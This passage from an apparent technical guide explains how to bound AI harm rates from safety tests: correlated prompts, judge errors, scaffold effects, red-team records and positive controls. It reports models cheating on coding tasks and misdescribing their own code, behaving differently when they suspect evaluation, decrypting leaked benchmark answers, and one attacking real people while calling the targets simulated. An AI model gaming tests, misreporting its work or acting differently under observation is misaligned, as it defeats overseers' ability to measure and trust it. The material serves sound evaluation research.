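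The effect of shared authorship is easy to overlook because templates by the same author may be only slightly correlated. Suppose six people each wrote 20 of the laboratory's templates, and prompts from different templates by the same author have a correlation of just 0.01. Each prompt then has a correlation of 0.1 with 24 others and of 0.01 with another 475. The design effect is 1 + 2.4 + 4.75 = 8.15, and the effective sample size drops to about 370. The weaker correlation adds more to the design effect than the stronger one because it applies to many more pairs of prompts. If one language model wrote all the templates, the laboratory can't measure this effect without templates from another author.

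Test conditions can also create clusters. In *Agent Evaluation Reliability*, Hardy, Azam and colleagues (2026) studied 22 tests of AI agents. An agent is a model that carries out tasks through a scaffold, the software that gives it tools and turns its outputs into actions. The researchers measured how reliably a test ranks models on a scale from 0 to 1, where 1 means the ranking would hold with new tasks and scaffolds. Most of the tests they examined in detail used only two scaffolds. With so few, even an infinite number of similar tasks would raise the reliability of the ranking by at most 0.097. They project that spreading the same number of tasks over nine tests instead of one would raise it from about 0.44 to 0.75.

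These results concern capability rankings, so the figures don't apply to upper bounds on harm. But the laboratory has the same problem if it sent all 3,000 prompts through one interface with one set of standing instructions, because more prompts sent the same way would not show how the model behaves under other instructions.

When in doubt, evaluators should choose the broader grouping, because a grouping that is too narrow makes the result look more precise than it is. However, broader groupings leave fewer clusters, and clustered standard errors are unreliable when there are only a few.

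### The 3,000 clean prompts recounted

The laboratory estimates ρ = 0.1 for its templates from the early version of the model. With 25 prompts per template, the design effect is 3.4, so the 3,000 prompts count as about 880 independent prompts. Using 880 in the formula for a clean result gives an upper bound of 0.34%, more than three times the rate the laboratory wants to claim.

If the laboratory writes another 25 prompts for each of its 120 templates, the effective sample size rises only to about 1,020. Writing those 3,000 prompts for 120 new templates instead would double it to about 1,760. Adding prompts from the original templates could never raise it above 1,200, which is 120 times the ceiling of ten per template.

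However, these figures are only approximate when the test finds no failures. The effective sample size matches the variance of the failure share, but the upper bound depends on the probability of seeing no failures. That probability depends on the whole distribution of failure rates across templates, so it can differ between distributions with the same variance. Kaur therefore calls the substitution a first-order heuristic and recommends a beta-binomial model instead.

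The beta-binomial model gives each template its own failure rate, drawn from a beta distribution, a flexible family of distributions between 0 and 1. Given that rate, the template's prompts fail independently. The distribution has two parameters, α and β. Its mean α/(α + β) is the harm rate p, and ρ equals 1/(α + β + 1), so at ρ = 0.1 the parameters add up to 9. The probability that a template with m prompts has no failures is:

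β/(α + β) × (β + 1)/(α + β + 1) × … × (β + m − 1)/(α + β + m − 1).

Raising this to the power of 120 and setting the result to 0.05 gives an upper bound of 0.20% for the whole test. A clean test would need about 1,480 independent prompts to give the same bound.

When harm is rare, an evaluator can estimate the number of independent tests by hand. A template that has passed j prompts is more likely to be one of the safer ones, so the next prompt is less likely to expose a failure. At ρ = 0.1, that next prompt counts as 9/(9 + j) of an independent test. The first prompt counts as a full test, the second as 9/10, the third as 9/11, and the 25th as 9/33. The 25 prompts add up to 12.3 independent tests per template, or about 1,480 for all 120 templates.

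| Test set (no failures, ρ = 0.1) | Effective sample size | Bound from effective sample size | Equivalent independent prompts, beta-binomial | Bound from beta-binomial |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 120 templates × 25 prompts | about 880 | 0.34% | about 1,480 | 0.20% |
| 120 templates × 50 prompts | about 1,020 | 0.29% | about 2,080 | 0.14% |
| 240 templates × 25 prompts | about 1,760 | 0.17% | about 2,960 | 0.10% |

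Under both methods, new templates are worth more than new prompts from old ones. In the beta-binomial model, though, the value of a template's prompts grows very slowly past 1/ρ, the ceiling in the other method. With its 120 templates, the laboratory would need 128 prompts from each, or 15,360 in all, to bring the bound below 0.1%. With 25 prompts per template, it would need 243 templates, or 6,075 prompts in all.

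The beta distribution is also an assumption. Suppose instead that the model never fails on most templates and fails about 10% of the time on a few. That also gives a ρ of about 0.1, but the 3,000 prompts are then equivalent to about 1,100 independent ones, and adding more prompts from the same templates could not raise that number above 1,200. A test with no failures can't show which pattern is right. The laboratory could report both bounds, 0.20% and 0.27%, but neither would support its claim.

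Correlation also makes a clean result weaker evidence of safety. In the beta-binomial model with ρ = 0.1, a model that fails on 1 in 1,000 requests has a 23% chance of passing all 3,000 prompts, and one that fails half as often has a 48% chance. The likelihood ratio is therefore 0.48, compared with 0.22 if the prompts were independent. Someone who started at even odds between these two failure rates should put the probability that the model is unsafe at 32% instead of 18%.

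### Finding ρ when the model never failed

An evaluator can't estimate ρ from the clean result. The estimate compares the variation between templates with the overall variation, p(1 − p), and both are zero when there are no failures. The model may be equally safe on all templates, or it may have a weakness that only a few unwritten templates would expose.

The most direct way to estimate ρ is to run the same prompts on a model that does fail, such as an early version, an older model, or the same model without its safeguards, and count the pairs of same-template prompts where it fails on both. In the laboratory's test of the early version, 36,000 pairs of prompts share a template. If failures were independent, a model that fails 2% of the time would fail on both prompts in about 14 of those pairs. The early version failed on both in 85, and this excess gives ρ = 0.1.

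The laboratory may be able to get enough failures for the calculation without a second model by counting borderline answers as failures. It can then check whether these failures cluster in certain templates. Applying the result to harmful answers assumes that they cluster in the same way as borderline ones.

Published results give a rough idea of which values of ρ are plausible. If the clusters in Miller's three tests were equal in size, the ratios would imply a ρ of about 0.1 for RACE-H, 0.3 for MGSM and 0.5 for DROP. NIST recommends generalized linear mixed models, which divide the variation in scores into differences between questions and inconsistency on the same question. The models NIST tested averaged about 83% on two reasoning tasks, one about tables of penguins and the other about logical fallacies. On the penguin task, scores varied more between questions and answers to the same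 question were more consistent, so repeating a question adds less information than it does on the logical fallacies task.

None of these values has to hold for the final model. Safety training may remove the failures that were common across templates and leave a few that still work, which would raise ρ. Kaur's reporting template accordingly allows an upper bound on ρ in place of an estimate. Evaluators can also show how the result changes over a range of values, as in this table for the 120 templates with 25 clean prompts each:

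| ρ | Effective sample size | Equivalent independent prompts, beta-binomial | Upper bound, beta-binomial |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3,000 | 3,000 | 0.0998% |
| 0.01 | 2,419 | 2,690 | 0.11% |
| 0.05 | 1,364 | 1,950 | 0.15% |
| 0.1 | 882 | 1,480 | 0.20% |
| 0.3 | 366 | 750 | 0.40% |
| 0.5 | 231 | 460 | 0.65% |
| 1 | 120 | 120 | 2.5% |

The laboratory had only five more prompts than it needed to support a claim of less than 0.1%, so even a correlation of 0.01 would leave that claim unsupported for requests in general. The prompts would still support a claim of less than 1% at any correlation up to 0.5.

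### How much repetition there is in practice

The strongest correlations come from asking a model the same thing repeatedly. Evaluators often do this with AI judges, the models that grade other models' answers, in the hope that errors will average out. *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (Zhang and Martinez, 2025) tested how much the repetition adds. Seven freely downloadable models judged whether 250 answers to reasoning questions agreed with a reference answer. Each model rated each answer ten times under each of three prompts, and the study compared the resulting 52,500 judgements with human labels.

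On the 150 answers from the more balanced of the researchers' two question sets, the correlation ρ was between 0.50 and 0.93, so ten ratings were worth between 1.07 and 1.81 independent ones. Going from ten ratings to 20 would raise the effective number from 1.116 to 1.123 for the most consistent judge under the standard prompt, and from 1.81 to 1.89 for the least consistent. The researchers extrapolated the figures for 20 ratings from the correlation measured at ten.

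Zhang and Martinez estimated how often each judge wrongly accepted an answer, using a statistical model that ignores correlation between ratings. The model's 95% ranges did not include the rate computed from the human labels in any of the 42 combinations of judge, prompt and question set. The ranges from a beta-binomial version included the rate in 19 of 21 combinations on the balanced set, but in only 12 of 21 on the harder one, mostly because some judges did no better than chance without the reference answer. More ratings also don't correct a mistake that a judge makes every time.

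Different prompts can be redundant too. Spagliardi, Silva and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Safety Benchmarking via Item Response Theory*, examined six widely used safety tests with a method from educational testing. Item response theory gives each item a difficulty and a discrimination, which is how sharply the item separates safer models from less safe ones. In their version, the probability that a model responds safely is:

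1/(1 + e^(−a(θ − b))),

where θ is the model's safety, b is the item's difficulty and a is its discrimination. An item is most informative when its discrimination is high and the model has about an even chance of passing it. After each response, the program updates its estimate of θ and picks the most informative item left.

The researchers fitted the method to between 29 and 82 models per test, always holding back ten to check the results. They compared the ranking of those ten on the selected items with their ranking on the whole test. On AIR-Bench 2024, six of the 5,694 items were enough for a rank correlation of 0.91. Anthropic's red-team set needed 51 of its 1,000 items to reach 0.90, and a test of knowledge relevant to biological weapons needed 78 of 1,273.

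Selecting items carefully did not always help. On HarmBench, random items worked as well as selected ones. On SafetyBench, about 560 random items out of 11,435 reached 0.90, while the adaptive method did not reach that even with 3,000. Spagliardi and colleagues also caution that an item's difficulty and discrimination depend on the models they tested, and that safety may not be a single trait.

The other 5,688 AIR-Bench items are still useful for bounding a harm rate. An item that every model passes adds nothing to a ranking, and the researchers discarded items on which nearly all models behaved alike before they selected their fixed subsets. But those passes do matter for bounding a harm rate. Six independent clean items give an upper bound of 39%, while 5,694 give one of 0.05%. Correlation among the items would raise the second figure, but a ranking study does not measure by how much. The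 selected items would also give a biased estimate of the rate because they are not a random sample.

### Failures that only variants expose

Near-copies of a prompt can still be worth running, because they sometimes expose a failure that one version misses. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis et al., 2026) tested 18 models on 544 questions that are easy for people, arranged in families of four related prompts. The five best models answered 96% to 98% of the questions correctly on a single try, but averaged 85.8% when they had to succeed consistently across repeated tries and the variants in a family.

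These models failed in about 14% of families. If the outcomes within a family had been perfectly correlated, that figure would have been only 2% to 4%, the same as their failure rate on a single try, so the variants were far from identical tests. The questions measure basic competence rather than safety, and the researchers chose them partly because a failure would be surprising, so results may differ for other prompts.

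For the laboratory, the benefit depends on how often the model fails on a bad template. If it fails on 10% of that template's prompts, a single prompt has a 10% chance of exposing the problem and 25 prompts have a 93% chance. With 50 prompts the chance is 99.5%, so further prompts from that template would hardly ever reveal a problem the first 50 missed.

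## Find the errors that more items of the same kind cannot reduce

The laboratory can add independent tests by writing new templates, but it cannot remove a mistake that all its tests share. Evaluators should estimate the size of such mistakes before they pay for a larger test set, because once a test set is large enough, shared mistakes make up nearly all of the error.

### Where the gain from more items stops

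Statisticians often measure the accuracy of an estimate by its mean squared error, which is the average squared distance between the estimate and the truth over many repetitions of the test. It has two parts:

mean squared error = (systematic error)² + variance / effective sample size.

The variance is that of a single outcome, p(1 − p) for a measured failure rate p. Adding items reduces only the second part.

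Suppose a model's true harm rate is 1% and the judge that grades its outputs misses a tenth of the harmful ones. The evaluator will measure about 0.9% however many items the test has, so the systematic error is 0.1 percentage points. Sampling error falls to 0.1 percentage points at about 9,000 independent items. In the table, the total error is the square root of the mean squared error.

| Independent items | Sampling error (points) | Total error (points) | Typical 95% range | Chance that the range contains the true 1% |
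|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3,000 | 0.17 | 0.20 | 0.56–1.24% | 91% |
| 9,000 | 0.10 | 0.14 | 0.70–1.10% | 83% |
| 30,000 | 0.05 | 0.11 | 0.79–1.01% | 55% |
| 100,000 | 0.03 | 0.10 | 0.84–0.96% | 8% |

Going from 9,000 items to 100,000 reduces the total error by only about a quarter. The 95% range shrinks by 70%, but around the wrong value, so it will probably no longer contain the true harm rate. An evaluator who looks only at the range will think the estimate has improved a great deal.

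Sampling error equals systematic error when the number of items is the per-item variance divided by the square of the systematic error. That is about 200 items if the judge misses half the harmful outputs, and about 980,000 if it misses one in 100. These counts assume independent items. With the laboratory's 25 prompts per template and a correlation of 0.1 between prompts from the same template, it would take about 30,000 actual prompts to match 9,000 independent items.

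Evaluators can find a systematic error only by comparing the test with something outside it. The standard error won't show one, because evaluators calculate it from the differences between items, and a judge that misses the same share of harm everywhere adds nothing to those differences.

### Very large surveys and the big data paradox

Survey researchers sometimes get to make that comparison, because an election or an official count later reveals the truth. Meng (2018), in *Statistical Paradises and Paradoxes in Big Data*, derived an exact expression for the error of a survey average:

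error = r × √((1 − f)/f) × σ.

Here f is the share of the population that answered, σ is the standard deviation of the answers across the whole population, and r is the correlation between whether a person answers and what the answer is. In a random sample, r is zero on average.

Meng estimated that r was about −0.005 for support for Donald Trump in surveys before the 2016 US election, meaning that Trump's voters were very slightly under-represented. In a sample of 1% of eligible voters, about 2.3 million people, an r of this size produces an error of about 2.5 percentage points, the typical error of a random sample of 400. The usual margin of error for 2.3 million answers is less than 0.1 points. People therefore become more certain of a wrong answer as a biased sample grows, which Meng called the big data paradox.

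Bradley, Kuriwaki and colleagues (2021) found the same thing in *Unrepresentative Big Surveys Significantly Overestimated US Vaccine Uptake*. They compared three surveys with the US government's count of adults who had received a first dose of a COVID-19 vaccine. A survey of Facebook users collected about 250,000 responses a week, and in May 2021 it overestimated uptake by 17 percentage points. They calculated that this survey was no more accurate than a random sample of ten people. A Census Bureau survey with about 75,000 responses every two weeks was 14 points too high. The third, an online panel run by Axios and Ipsos, had only about 1,000 responses a week, but it followed good survey practice and gave reliable estimates.

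In a safety evaluation, r is the correlation between whether a situation gets into the test set and whether the model fails in it. There is reason to expect r to be negative, because people who write tests think first of well-known dangers, and developers have usually trained the model on those same dangers. But before release, evaluators seldom have anything like the government's vaccine count to check their results against, so they have to look for likely sources of error one at a time.

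### Mistakes by the judge

A judge can miss harmful outputs or flag harmless ones. The rate that the evaluator measures is:

measured rate = harm rate × share of harmful outputs caught + (1 − harm rate) × share of harmless outputs flagged.

Suppose a judge catches 90% of harmful outputs and wrongly flags one harmless output in 1,000. If the true harm rate is 1%, the two kinds of mistake nearly cancel and the measured rate is 1.0%. If the true rate is 0.1%, the measured rate is 0.19%, almost double. A judge that was accurate on a model with frequent failures can therefore be badly off on a safer one.

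A clean result has no flagged outputs to dispute, so misses matter more than false alarms. The laboratory can correct for misses by dividing the upper bound by the share of harmful outputs that the judge catches. Its bound was 0.20% after allowing for correlation within templates, and becomes 0.22% if the judge catches 90% of harmful outputs. More prompts would still lower this bound. But if the judge never recognises harmful code, the share for code is zero, and a clean result puts no bound on harmful code, even with a million prompts. The laboratory should therefore measure the share separately for each kind of harm.

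Reading a random sample of the outputs that passed is a slow way to estimate the judge's miss rate, because at a harm rate of 1 in 1,000 the whole test would contain only about three harmful outputs. It is quicker to take outputs that people have confirmed as harmful, for example from a version of the model without safeguards, and count how many the judge catches. If it misses 10 of 100, the 95% range for its miss rate is about 5% to 18%. With a miss rate of 18%, the laboratory's bound rises to 0.24%, at slightly less than 95% confidence because either limit could be wrong.

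In the earlier example with a 1% harm rate, the evaluator could use those 100 outputs to correct the estimate. That would cut the judge's contribution to the error from 0.1 points to about 0.03, which no number of extra prompts could do. The correction assumes that the judge catches the tested model's harmful outputs as reliably as it catches the confirmed ones. A more capable model might cause harm in ways that are harder to spot.

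*Safety Under Scaffolding* (Gringras, 2026) gives an idea of how uneven judges can be. It tested six leading models on four safety benchmarks, with 60,112 scored evaluations. Three benchmarks were multiple-choice, so a program could check the answers against a key. An AI judge graded the fourth, which tests whether a model refuses dangerous requests without refusing harmless ones. When a second model regraded about 200 responses drawn from all four benchmarks, it agreed with the original scores 90% of the time.

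Agreement was weaker than that figure implies on the refusal benchmark, the one where the scores depended on a judge. Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance (1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no more than chance), was only 0.49 there, compared with above 0.92 on two of the multiple-choice benchmarks. Gringras also tried replacing the judge with a program that looks for keywords typical of refusals. This would have created, reversed or overstated four of five exploratory findings. Even when two judges agree, they may be making the same mistakes, so a person needs to grade some of the outputs without seeing the judges' scores.

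Reading raw outputs also exposes bugs. In one part of Gringras's work, a faulty text-matching rule produced a gap of 48 percentage points between two set-ups, which Gringras found only by reading the responses next to their scores. But skimming isn't enough. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) describes tests that gave Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 a chance to cheat on programming tasks. The grader flagged some solutions as cheating, and these first looked like false alarms because the model's explanations were so reasonable. Closer inspection showed that the model had misdescribed the numbers in its own code.

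### Format, scoring and set-up

Even with a perfect judge, the result depends on how the evaluator asks the question. In a separate experiment, Gringras gave five models 220 items, both with and without answer options, and collected 4,400 responses. The table shows the share of safe or correct responses for four of the five tests, with differences calculated before rounding.

| Test | With answer options | Open-ended | Difference (points) |
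|---|---|---|---|
| Sycophancy (resisting the user's opinion) | 33.7% | 53.3% | +19.6 |
| TruthfulQA (avoiding common misconceptions) | 79.3% | 85.0% | +5.7 |
| BBQ (avoiding social bias) | 94.3% | 99.2% | +4.8 |
| MMLU (general knowledge, not a safety test) | 85.4% | 76.2% | −9.2 |

An answer key scored the multiple-choice format and an AI judge scored the open-ended one, so the differences combine the effects of format and scoring. Gringras does not conclude that the models are safer without answer options. The more accurate format depends on the claim, and is probably the open-ended one for a chatbot whose users type free text. Adding multiple-choice items would only make the multiple-choice figure more precise.

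Comparing two models on the same test cancels such errors only if the error is the same for both. On sycophancy, removing the options raised GPT-5.2's score by 2.9 points and Claude Opus 4.6's by 32.9. GPT-5.2 was the best of the five models in one format, and Opus 4.6 was the best in the other.

The main study varied the scaffold, the software around the model. One scaffold, called map-reduce, splits a question into parts, has the model answer each part and then combines the answers. It lowered the share of safe responses by 7.3 percentage points, with a 95% range of 6.4 to 8.1. That estimate is precise, but much of the loss came from the test's format, at least for four of the five models. The scaffold had dropped the answer options from nearly all the sub-questions. When Gringras put them back on 200 items, those four models regained between 40% and 91% of what they had lost, and the fifth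 regained nothing.

Averages across models can also hide large changes. On sycophancy, map-reduce changed the pooled score by only 0.4 points, while Opus 4.6 lost 16.8 points and Llama 4 gained 18.8. A low failure rate in one set-up also does not guarantee a low rate in another. DeepSeek V3.2 gave biased answers to 2.7% of the BBQ questions when Gringras asked them directly and to 28.9% under map-reduce.

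Gringras also estimated the reliability of a single safety score for each model that combines all four benchmarks. Reliability here is roughly the share of the variation in the combined scores that comes from lasting differences between models, which would show up again on other benchmarks of the same kind. The estimate was 0.251, with a 95% range from 0 to 0.879, so the combined score could be anywhere from useless to very reliable.

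The range is so wide because the 60,112 evaluations cover only six models and four benchmarks. Thousands of items can establish how each model does on each benchmark, but four benchmarks are too few to establish whether a model that does well on them would do well on a fifth. For six models and four benchmarks, with every score known exactly and the same estimate of 0.251, the standard formula for such a range gives 0 to 0.88. That is almost the range Gringras found, so nearly all of the width comes from the small numbers of models and benchmarks, and a million more items from the same four benchmarks would hardly narrow it.

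An evaluator can detect errors of this kind by running part of the test in several set-ups and comparing the results. The laboratory sent all its prompts in one form. It could run 300 of them, spread over all 120 templates, with each set of standing instructions, tools and scaffolds that its customers will use. That would reveal shifts of several percentage points, but not of a tenth of a point. If the results differ, the laboratory should make a separate claim for each set-up or run the full test on the worst one. Gringras also recommends testing each set-up.

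The study measured bias, sycophancy, truthfulness and refusals. It did not examine whether tests for deception or for help with weapons depend on format in the same way. Gringras used Opus 4.6, one of the models tested, to build much of the study's software, but the map-reduce loss was still 5.6 points when Gringras excluded that model.

### Tests that differ from real use

A test can be well scored and sensibly set up but still contain the wrong situations. Kaur compared the harmful requests in the public test sets AdvBench and HarmBench with 9,089 queries that real users had sent to chatbots. The benchmark prompts were more than three times as similar to one another as to the user queries, both in their words and in a neural network's representation of their meaning. By two other measures, though, the benchmarks were about as far from each other as from the user queries. Similar results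 on the two benchmarks therefore wouldn't show that either represents real use.

Kaur acknowledges that this comparison is limited. The queries come from ordinary use, so we shouldn't expect a set of harmful requests to resemble them closely. The benchmarks could still resemble what attackers send, but checking that would require a large collection of real attacks, and Kaur knows of no public one. Similar wording is also only a rough guide to whether a model will fail.

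A clean test result bounds the harm rate only for the situations the test draws from. Extending that bound to deployment requires an assumption about how those situations relate to the ones in deployment, because all the failures could occur in situations that the test rarely includes.

Evaluators can write the assumption down and calculate how it changes the bound. If the laboratory assumes that no kind of request is more than ten times as common in real use as in its test, the harm rate in use can be at most ten times the test rate, so a bound of 0.24% becomes 2.4%. More prompts would lower that figure. Suppose instead that real use matches the test except for 1% of requests, which are of a kind the templates leave out, such as the late stages of a long conversation. The model might fail on every one of those requests, so the bound is about 1.2%, and no number of prompts from the existing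 templates could bring it below 1%.

The laboratory can measure the share of uncovered requests by drawing a random sample of conversations with an earlier model and having people mark those that no template resembles. If all of 300 conversations are covered, the rule of three gives an upper bound of 1% on the uncovered share. Supporting a claim of less than 0.1% would take about 3,000 conversations, again all covered. The laboratory can then write tests for any uncovered kinds of request and weight its results by how common each kind is in use. A sample of past traffic won't contain attacks that people invent after release, so this check suits claims about ordinary users better than claims about attackers.

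### Models that recognise a test

Evaluation awareness is a harder kind of mismatch, because the difference is in what the model thinks the situation is. *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), a summary of tests by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), reports that in one pre-release test Claude Mythos 5.2 considered in 96% of episodes whether it was being evaluated. According to *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news account of the findings by 凤凰网, Google's Gemini 4 Argon wrote in its reasoning that the evaluator was reading its thoughts.

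Suppose a model passes 3,000 independent items, suspects a test in 96% of them, and behaves differently when it does. Only 120 items then show how it behaves when it suspects nothing, and the upper bound on its failure rate in that condition is about 2.5% instead of 0.1%. The laboratory would need about 75,000 items to bring the bound back to 0.1%. Even this is optimistic, since the items that raise no suspicion are probably unusual in other ways. But the problem may also be smaller than this calculation suggests, because a model that considers whether it is in a test may decide that it isn't, or behave the same either way.

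Evaluators can look for evaluation awareness in the model's written reasoning, but this gives only a lower bound on how often it occurs, because models can increasingly reason without writing anything down. 凤凰网 reports that in the institute's tests, GPT-6 Astra solved mathematics problems that would take a strong student about 40 minutes, without any written working. The limit for the models tested before it was about six minutes. In the institute's technical report, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) conclude that many of the properties that make it possible to monitor models are weakening, some faster than they had expected.

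Developers can also examine the model's internal activity. For the Mythos 5.2 system card, Anthropic had an investigator examine audit transcripts with tools that read the model's internal states, then had an AI judge score the transcripts for evaluation awareness from 1 to 10. A score of 6 or more means that the awareness was connected to a concrete choice the model made. Mythos 5.2 reached that score in 43% of transcripts, compared with 32% to 36% for three earlier models. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) objects that the card gives little or no estimate of the direction or size of the awareness's effect on the model's behaviour. Readers can't correct the results for that effect using the 43% alone.

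Evaluators can measure the effect by changing what the model believes and checking whether it acts differently. peralice did this with a programming task that offered a way to cheat. Fable 5.2 cheated in 34% of runs, but in only 7% when the prompt began with a line stating that the task was part of a benchmark of agents' behaviour. For the older Fable 5.1, the rate fell only from 57% to 53%. This was a quick experiment on a single task, and peralice calls it tentative. It also doesn't measure the gap between testing and real use, because the model may already have suspected a test in some runs without the extra line.

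Evaluation awareness can make models look either safer or more dangerous than they are, so evaluators cannot treat every measured harm rate as a minimum. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) examined the hacking exercise in which Claude Mythos 5 attacked real people outside the test. In simulated repetitions, the model often reasoned that its targets were part of a simulation and gave invalid grounds for thinking so. It also attacked frequently in situations where, when asked directly, it said an attack would harm real people. The researchers recommend that evaluators treat bad behaviour as important evidence even when the model's reasoning mentions a simulation.

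Adding more items in the same style does little to reduce evaluation awareness, and may make the style easier to recognise. Evaluators can build tests from real conversations and working environments, and repeat some of them with the cues to a test removed or made obvious. If behaviour changes with the cues, the results without them deserve more weight. Sometimes the tests can't settle whether a model is safe. According to *where we are on evaluation awareness*, the outside evaluator Apollo Research saw so much evaluation awareness in early versions of Opus 4.6 that it doubted it could learn much about the model's alignment without substantial further experiments. Decision-makers can at least leave a margin for errors that nobody can measure. Apollo Research (2026) notes that the European Union's Code of Practice for AI developers requires safety margins that take account of the limitations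 of risk assessments.

### Choosing a model on its own tests

A developer can also spoil a test by using it during the model's development. Suppose the laboratory saves 20 versions of its model during training, runs the 3,000 prompts on each, and releases one that has no failures. If every version has a harm rate of exactly 1 in 1,000, each has a 5% chance of passing. If their outcomes are independent, the chance that at least one passes is 64%. The laboratory would then report a bound of 0.1% for a model that passed by chance.

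More items do help with this kind of luck. If the laboratory divides the 5% chance of error among the 20 versions, as it would among policy areas, the bound doubles to 0.2%. Doubling the number of independent prompts would bring it back to 0.1%. But the laboratory has to know how many versions it tried, and a report that describes only the released model omits that number.

Training on the test does more lasting damage. If developers train the model to refuse each prompt it failed and then rerun the test, they will eventually get a clean result whether or not the model has become safer on other requests. Adding new prompts and training on the failures in the same way only lengthens the list of memorised refusals. Prompts from the same template are also too similar to split between training and testing.

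A fresh set of prompts from new templates, written by people who haven't seen the old ones, will show whether this has happened. Suppose the model has no failures on the 3,000 old prompts and fails on three of 300 new ones, each from a different template. If the harm rate were the same on both sets, the chance of all three failures falling among the new prompts would be less than 1 in 1,000. The laboratory should then base its claim on the new prompts. Once it trains the model on those failures, it needs another fresh set.

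The surest protection is to keep a set of templates that the developers never see and to run it once, on the model they intend to release. The set also has to stay off the internet. Anthropic's *Eval awareness in Claude Opus 4.6’s BrowseComp performance* (2026) describes a test of how well models find information on the web, the answers to which had leaked through papers, blog posts and code repositories. In some cases the model recognised which test it was taking and decrypted the answers. Kaur proposes that independent bodies hold such test sets and control access to them.

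## Read a red-team record

A held-out test set covers only the situations its creators thought of. Red-teamers can find others because they choose each request after seeing how the model answered the last one. But this also makes their records harder to turn into a probability.

People use red-team records to learn what kinds of failure a model has and to estimate how likely it is to fail. One transcript can be enough to show that a kind of failure exists. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, call this use of red-teaming an "existence proof". By Kaur's method for weighing such evidence, if testers reproduce a harmful output and the chance of a false finding is 1%, the odds that the model can produce that output rise 100-fold.

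Estimating how likely failure is requires a count of independent trials.

### A campaign counts as one trial

Suppose the laboratory red-teams its final model with a language model that writes requests and adjusts them based on the answers. It does five runs of 200 messages each, and none of the messages gets a harmful output. If the 1,000 messages were independent trials, the 95% upper bound on the success rate per message would be 0.3%. But each message depends on the earlier answers in its run, so the laboratory has only five independent trials. It can conclude, with 95% confidence, only that a run like these succeeds less than 45% of the time.

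Each message depends on the answers before it, so a tester who starts with a poor idea may spend the next hundred messages refining it. Kaur therefore counts an expert's hundred messages as one trial, and thinks evaluators are most likely to misuse these formulas in their own favour by counting each message separately.

An independent repetition has to start from the beginning, with a different operator or random seed and no shared state. Human testers shouldn't read each other's notes, and an automated red-teamer shouldn't keep its memory from earlier runs. Trajectory Labs' campaigns against Claude Fable 5.1 count as independent repetitions only if its testers did not share what they learned. Even independent runs of one program measure only how well the model resists that program.

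### How well a campaign tells safe from unsafe models

The strength of a clean record also depends on two success rates. Kaur writes q1 for the probability that a campaign gets harmful output from an unsafe model and q0 for the same probability with a safe model. The likelihood ratio of n failed campaigns is [(1 − q1)/(1 − q0)]^n, which has the same form as the ratio for a fixed benchmark. Kaur then measures the evidence from each failed campaign in bits:

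evidence per campaign = |log2[(1 − q1)/(1 − q0)]|.

Evidence that a model is safe can be measured in bits, each of which halves the odds that the model is unsafe. Suppose a red-team campaign succeeds against 90% of unsafe models and 10% of safe ones. An unsafe model then has a 10% chance of withstanding the campaign, and a safe model has a 90% chance. If a model withstands it, the odds that the model is unsafe fall to 1/9 of what they were, which is 3.17 bits of evidence.

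If the campaign also succeeds against 85% of safe models, the ratio is 10%/15%, or 0.58 bits. Five such campaigns give 2.92 bits, slightly less than one campaign of the better kind. The table shows these and other cases, with success rates that Kaur chose for illustration.

| Clean result | q1 | q0 | Evidence (bits) | A 50% probability of being unsafe becomes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 520 fixed prompts | 0.001 | 0.0005 | 0.38 | 44% |
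| 1 campaign | 0.9 | 0.1 | 3.17 | 10% |
| 5 campaigns | 0.9 | 0.1 | 15.85 | 0.002% |
| 5 campaigns | 0.9 | 0.85 | 2.92 | 12% |
| 5 campaigns | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0 | 50% |

Matching one campaign at 0.9 against 0.1 would take about 4,400 fixed prompts at the rates in the top row. An evaluator with a limited budget may therefore gain more from a procedure that separates safe from unsafe models than from a longer list of prompts.

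A procedure that breaks nearly every model, safe or unsafe, provides little evidence when it succeeds, because a success multiplies the odds that the model is unsafe by q1/q0. That factor is 9 for the better campaign in the table, but only 1.06 when the rates are 0.9 and 0.85. Kaur therefore objects to reporting only q1, the success rate against unsafe models.

### Positive controls

To measure q1, evaluators run the campaign on a positive control, a model known to be dangerous. Kaur notes that laboratories routinely build such models but almost never report how often their red-teaming succeeds against these models. Without that rate, nobody can tell how much evidence of safety a clean record provides.

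The laboratory could measure q1 with the early version of its model, which failed on 2% of the prompts. If the red-teaming program succeeds in 40 of 50 runs against it, q1 is about 80%. Measuring q0 is harder because it requires a model that is safe enough, and the laboratory can't be certain it has one. If the program succeeds in 5 of 50 runs against an older model that the laboratory accepts as safe, q0 is about 10%.

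These rates give 2.17 bits per clean run, or about 11 bits for the five runs against the final model. But the 95% ranges from 50 runs are 66% to 90% for q1 and 3% to 22% for q0. At the least favourable values, 66% for q1 and 22% for q0, each clean run gives only 1.2 bits and all five give about 6. If the laboratory has no direct estimate of q0, Kaur suggests using an upper bound on it, which gives a lower bound on the evidence.

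A control can also show that a clean result was almost uninformative. *CleanScore* (2026) describes a way to check whether a model has an unfair advantage on the published form of a benchmark's questions. In simulations with 200 audited questions and a planted ten-point advantage, the full decision rule flagged the advantage in only 5% of audits on one benchmark and 11% on another. Even if the rule never raised a false alarm, a clean audit at the 5% rate would provide just 0.07 bits of evidence against an advantage of that size.

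The control may be too easy to catch. The laboratory's early version fails openly, so the 11 bits are evidence that the final model isn't as unsafe as the early one. They are much weaker evidence against a harm rate just above 1 in 1,000, or against a dangerous property that the model conceals. *AuditBench* (2026), a collection of models with hidden behaviours for testing audit methods, likewise notes that controls that admit their hidden behaviours when asked are trivial to detect and are poor stand-ins for a model that hides its aims. The researchers therefore trained their models, to varying degrees, not to admit their behaviours when asked directly.

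Evaluation awareness also weakens a control. If the final model recognises tests more often than the control does, q1 will be too high and the clean record will look stronger than it is. The model may also respond the same way to every campaign once it infers it is being tested. Kaur argues that this limits how much we can learn from any number of results.

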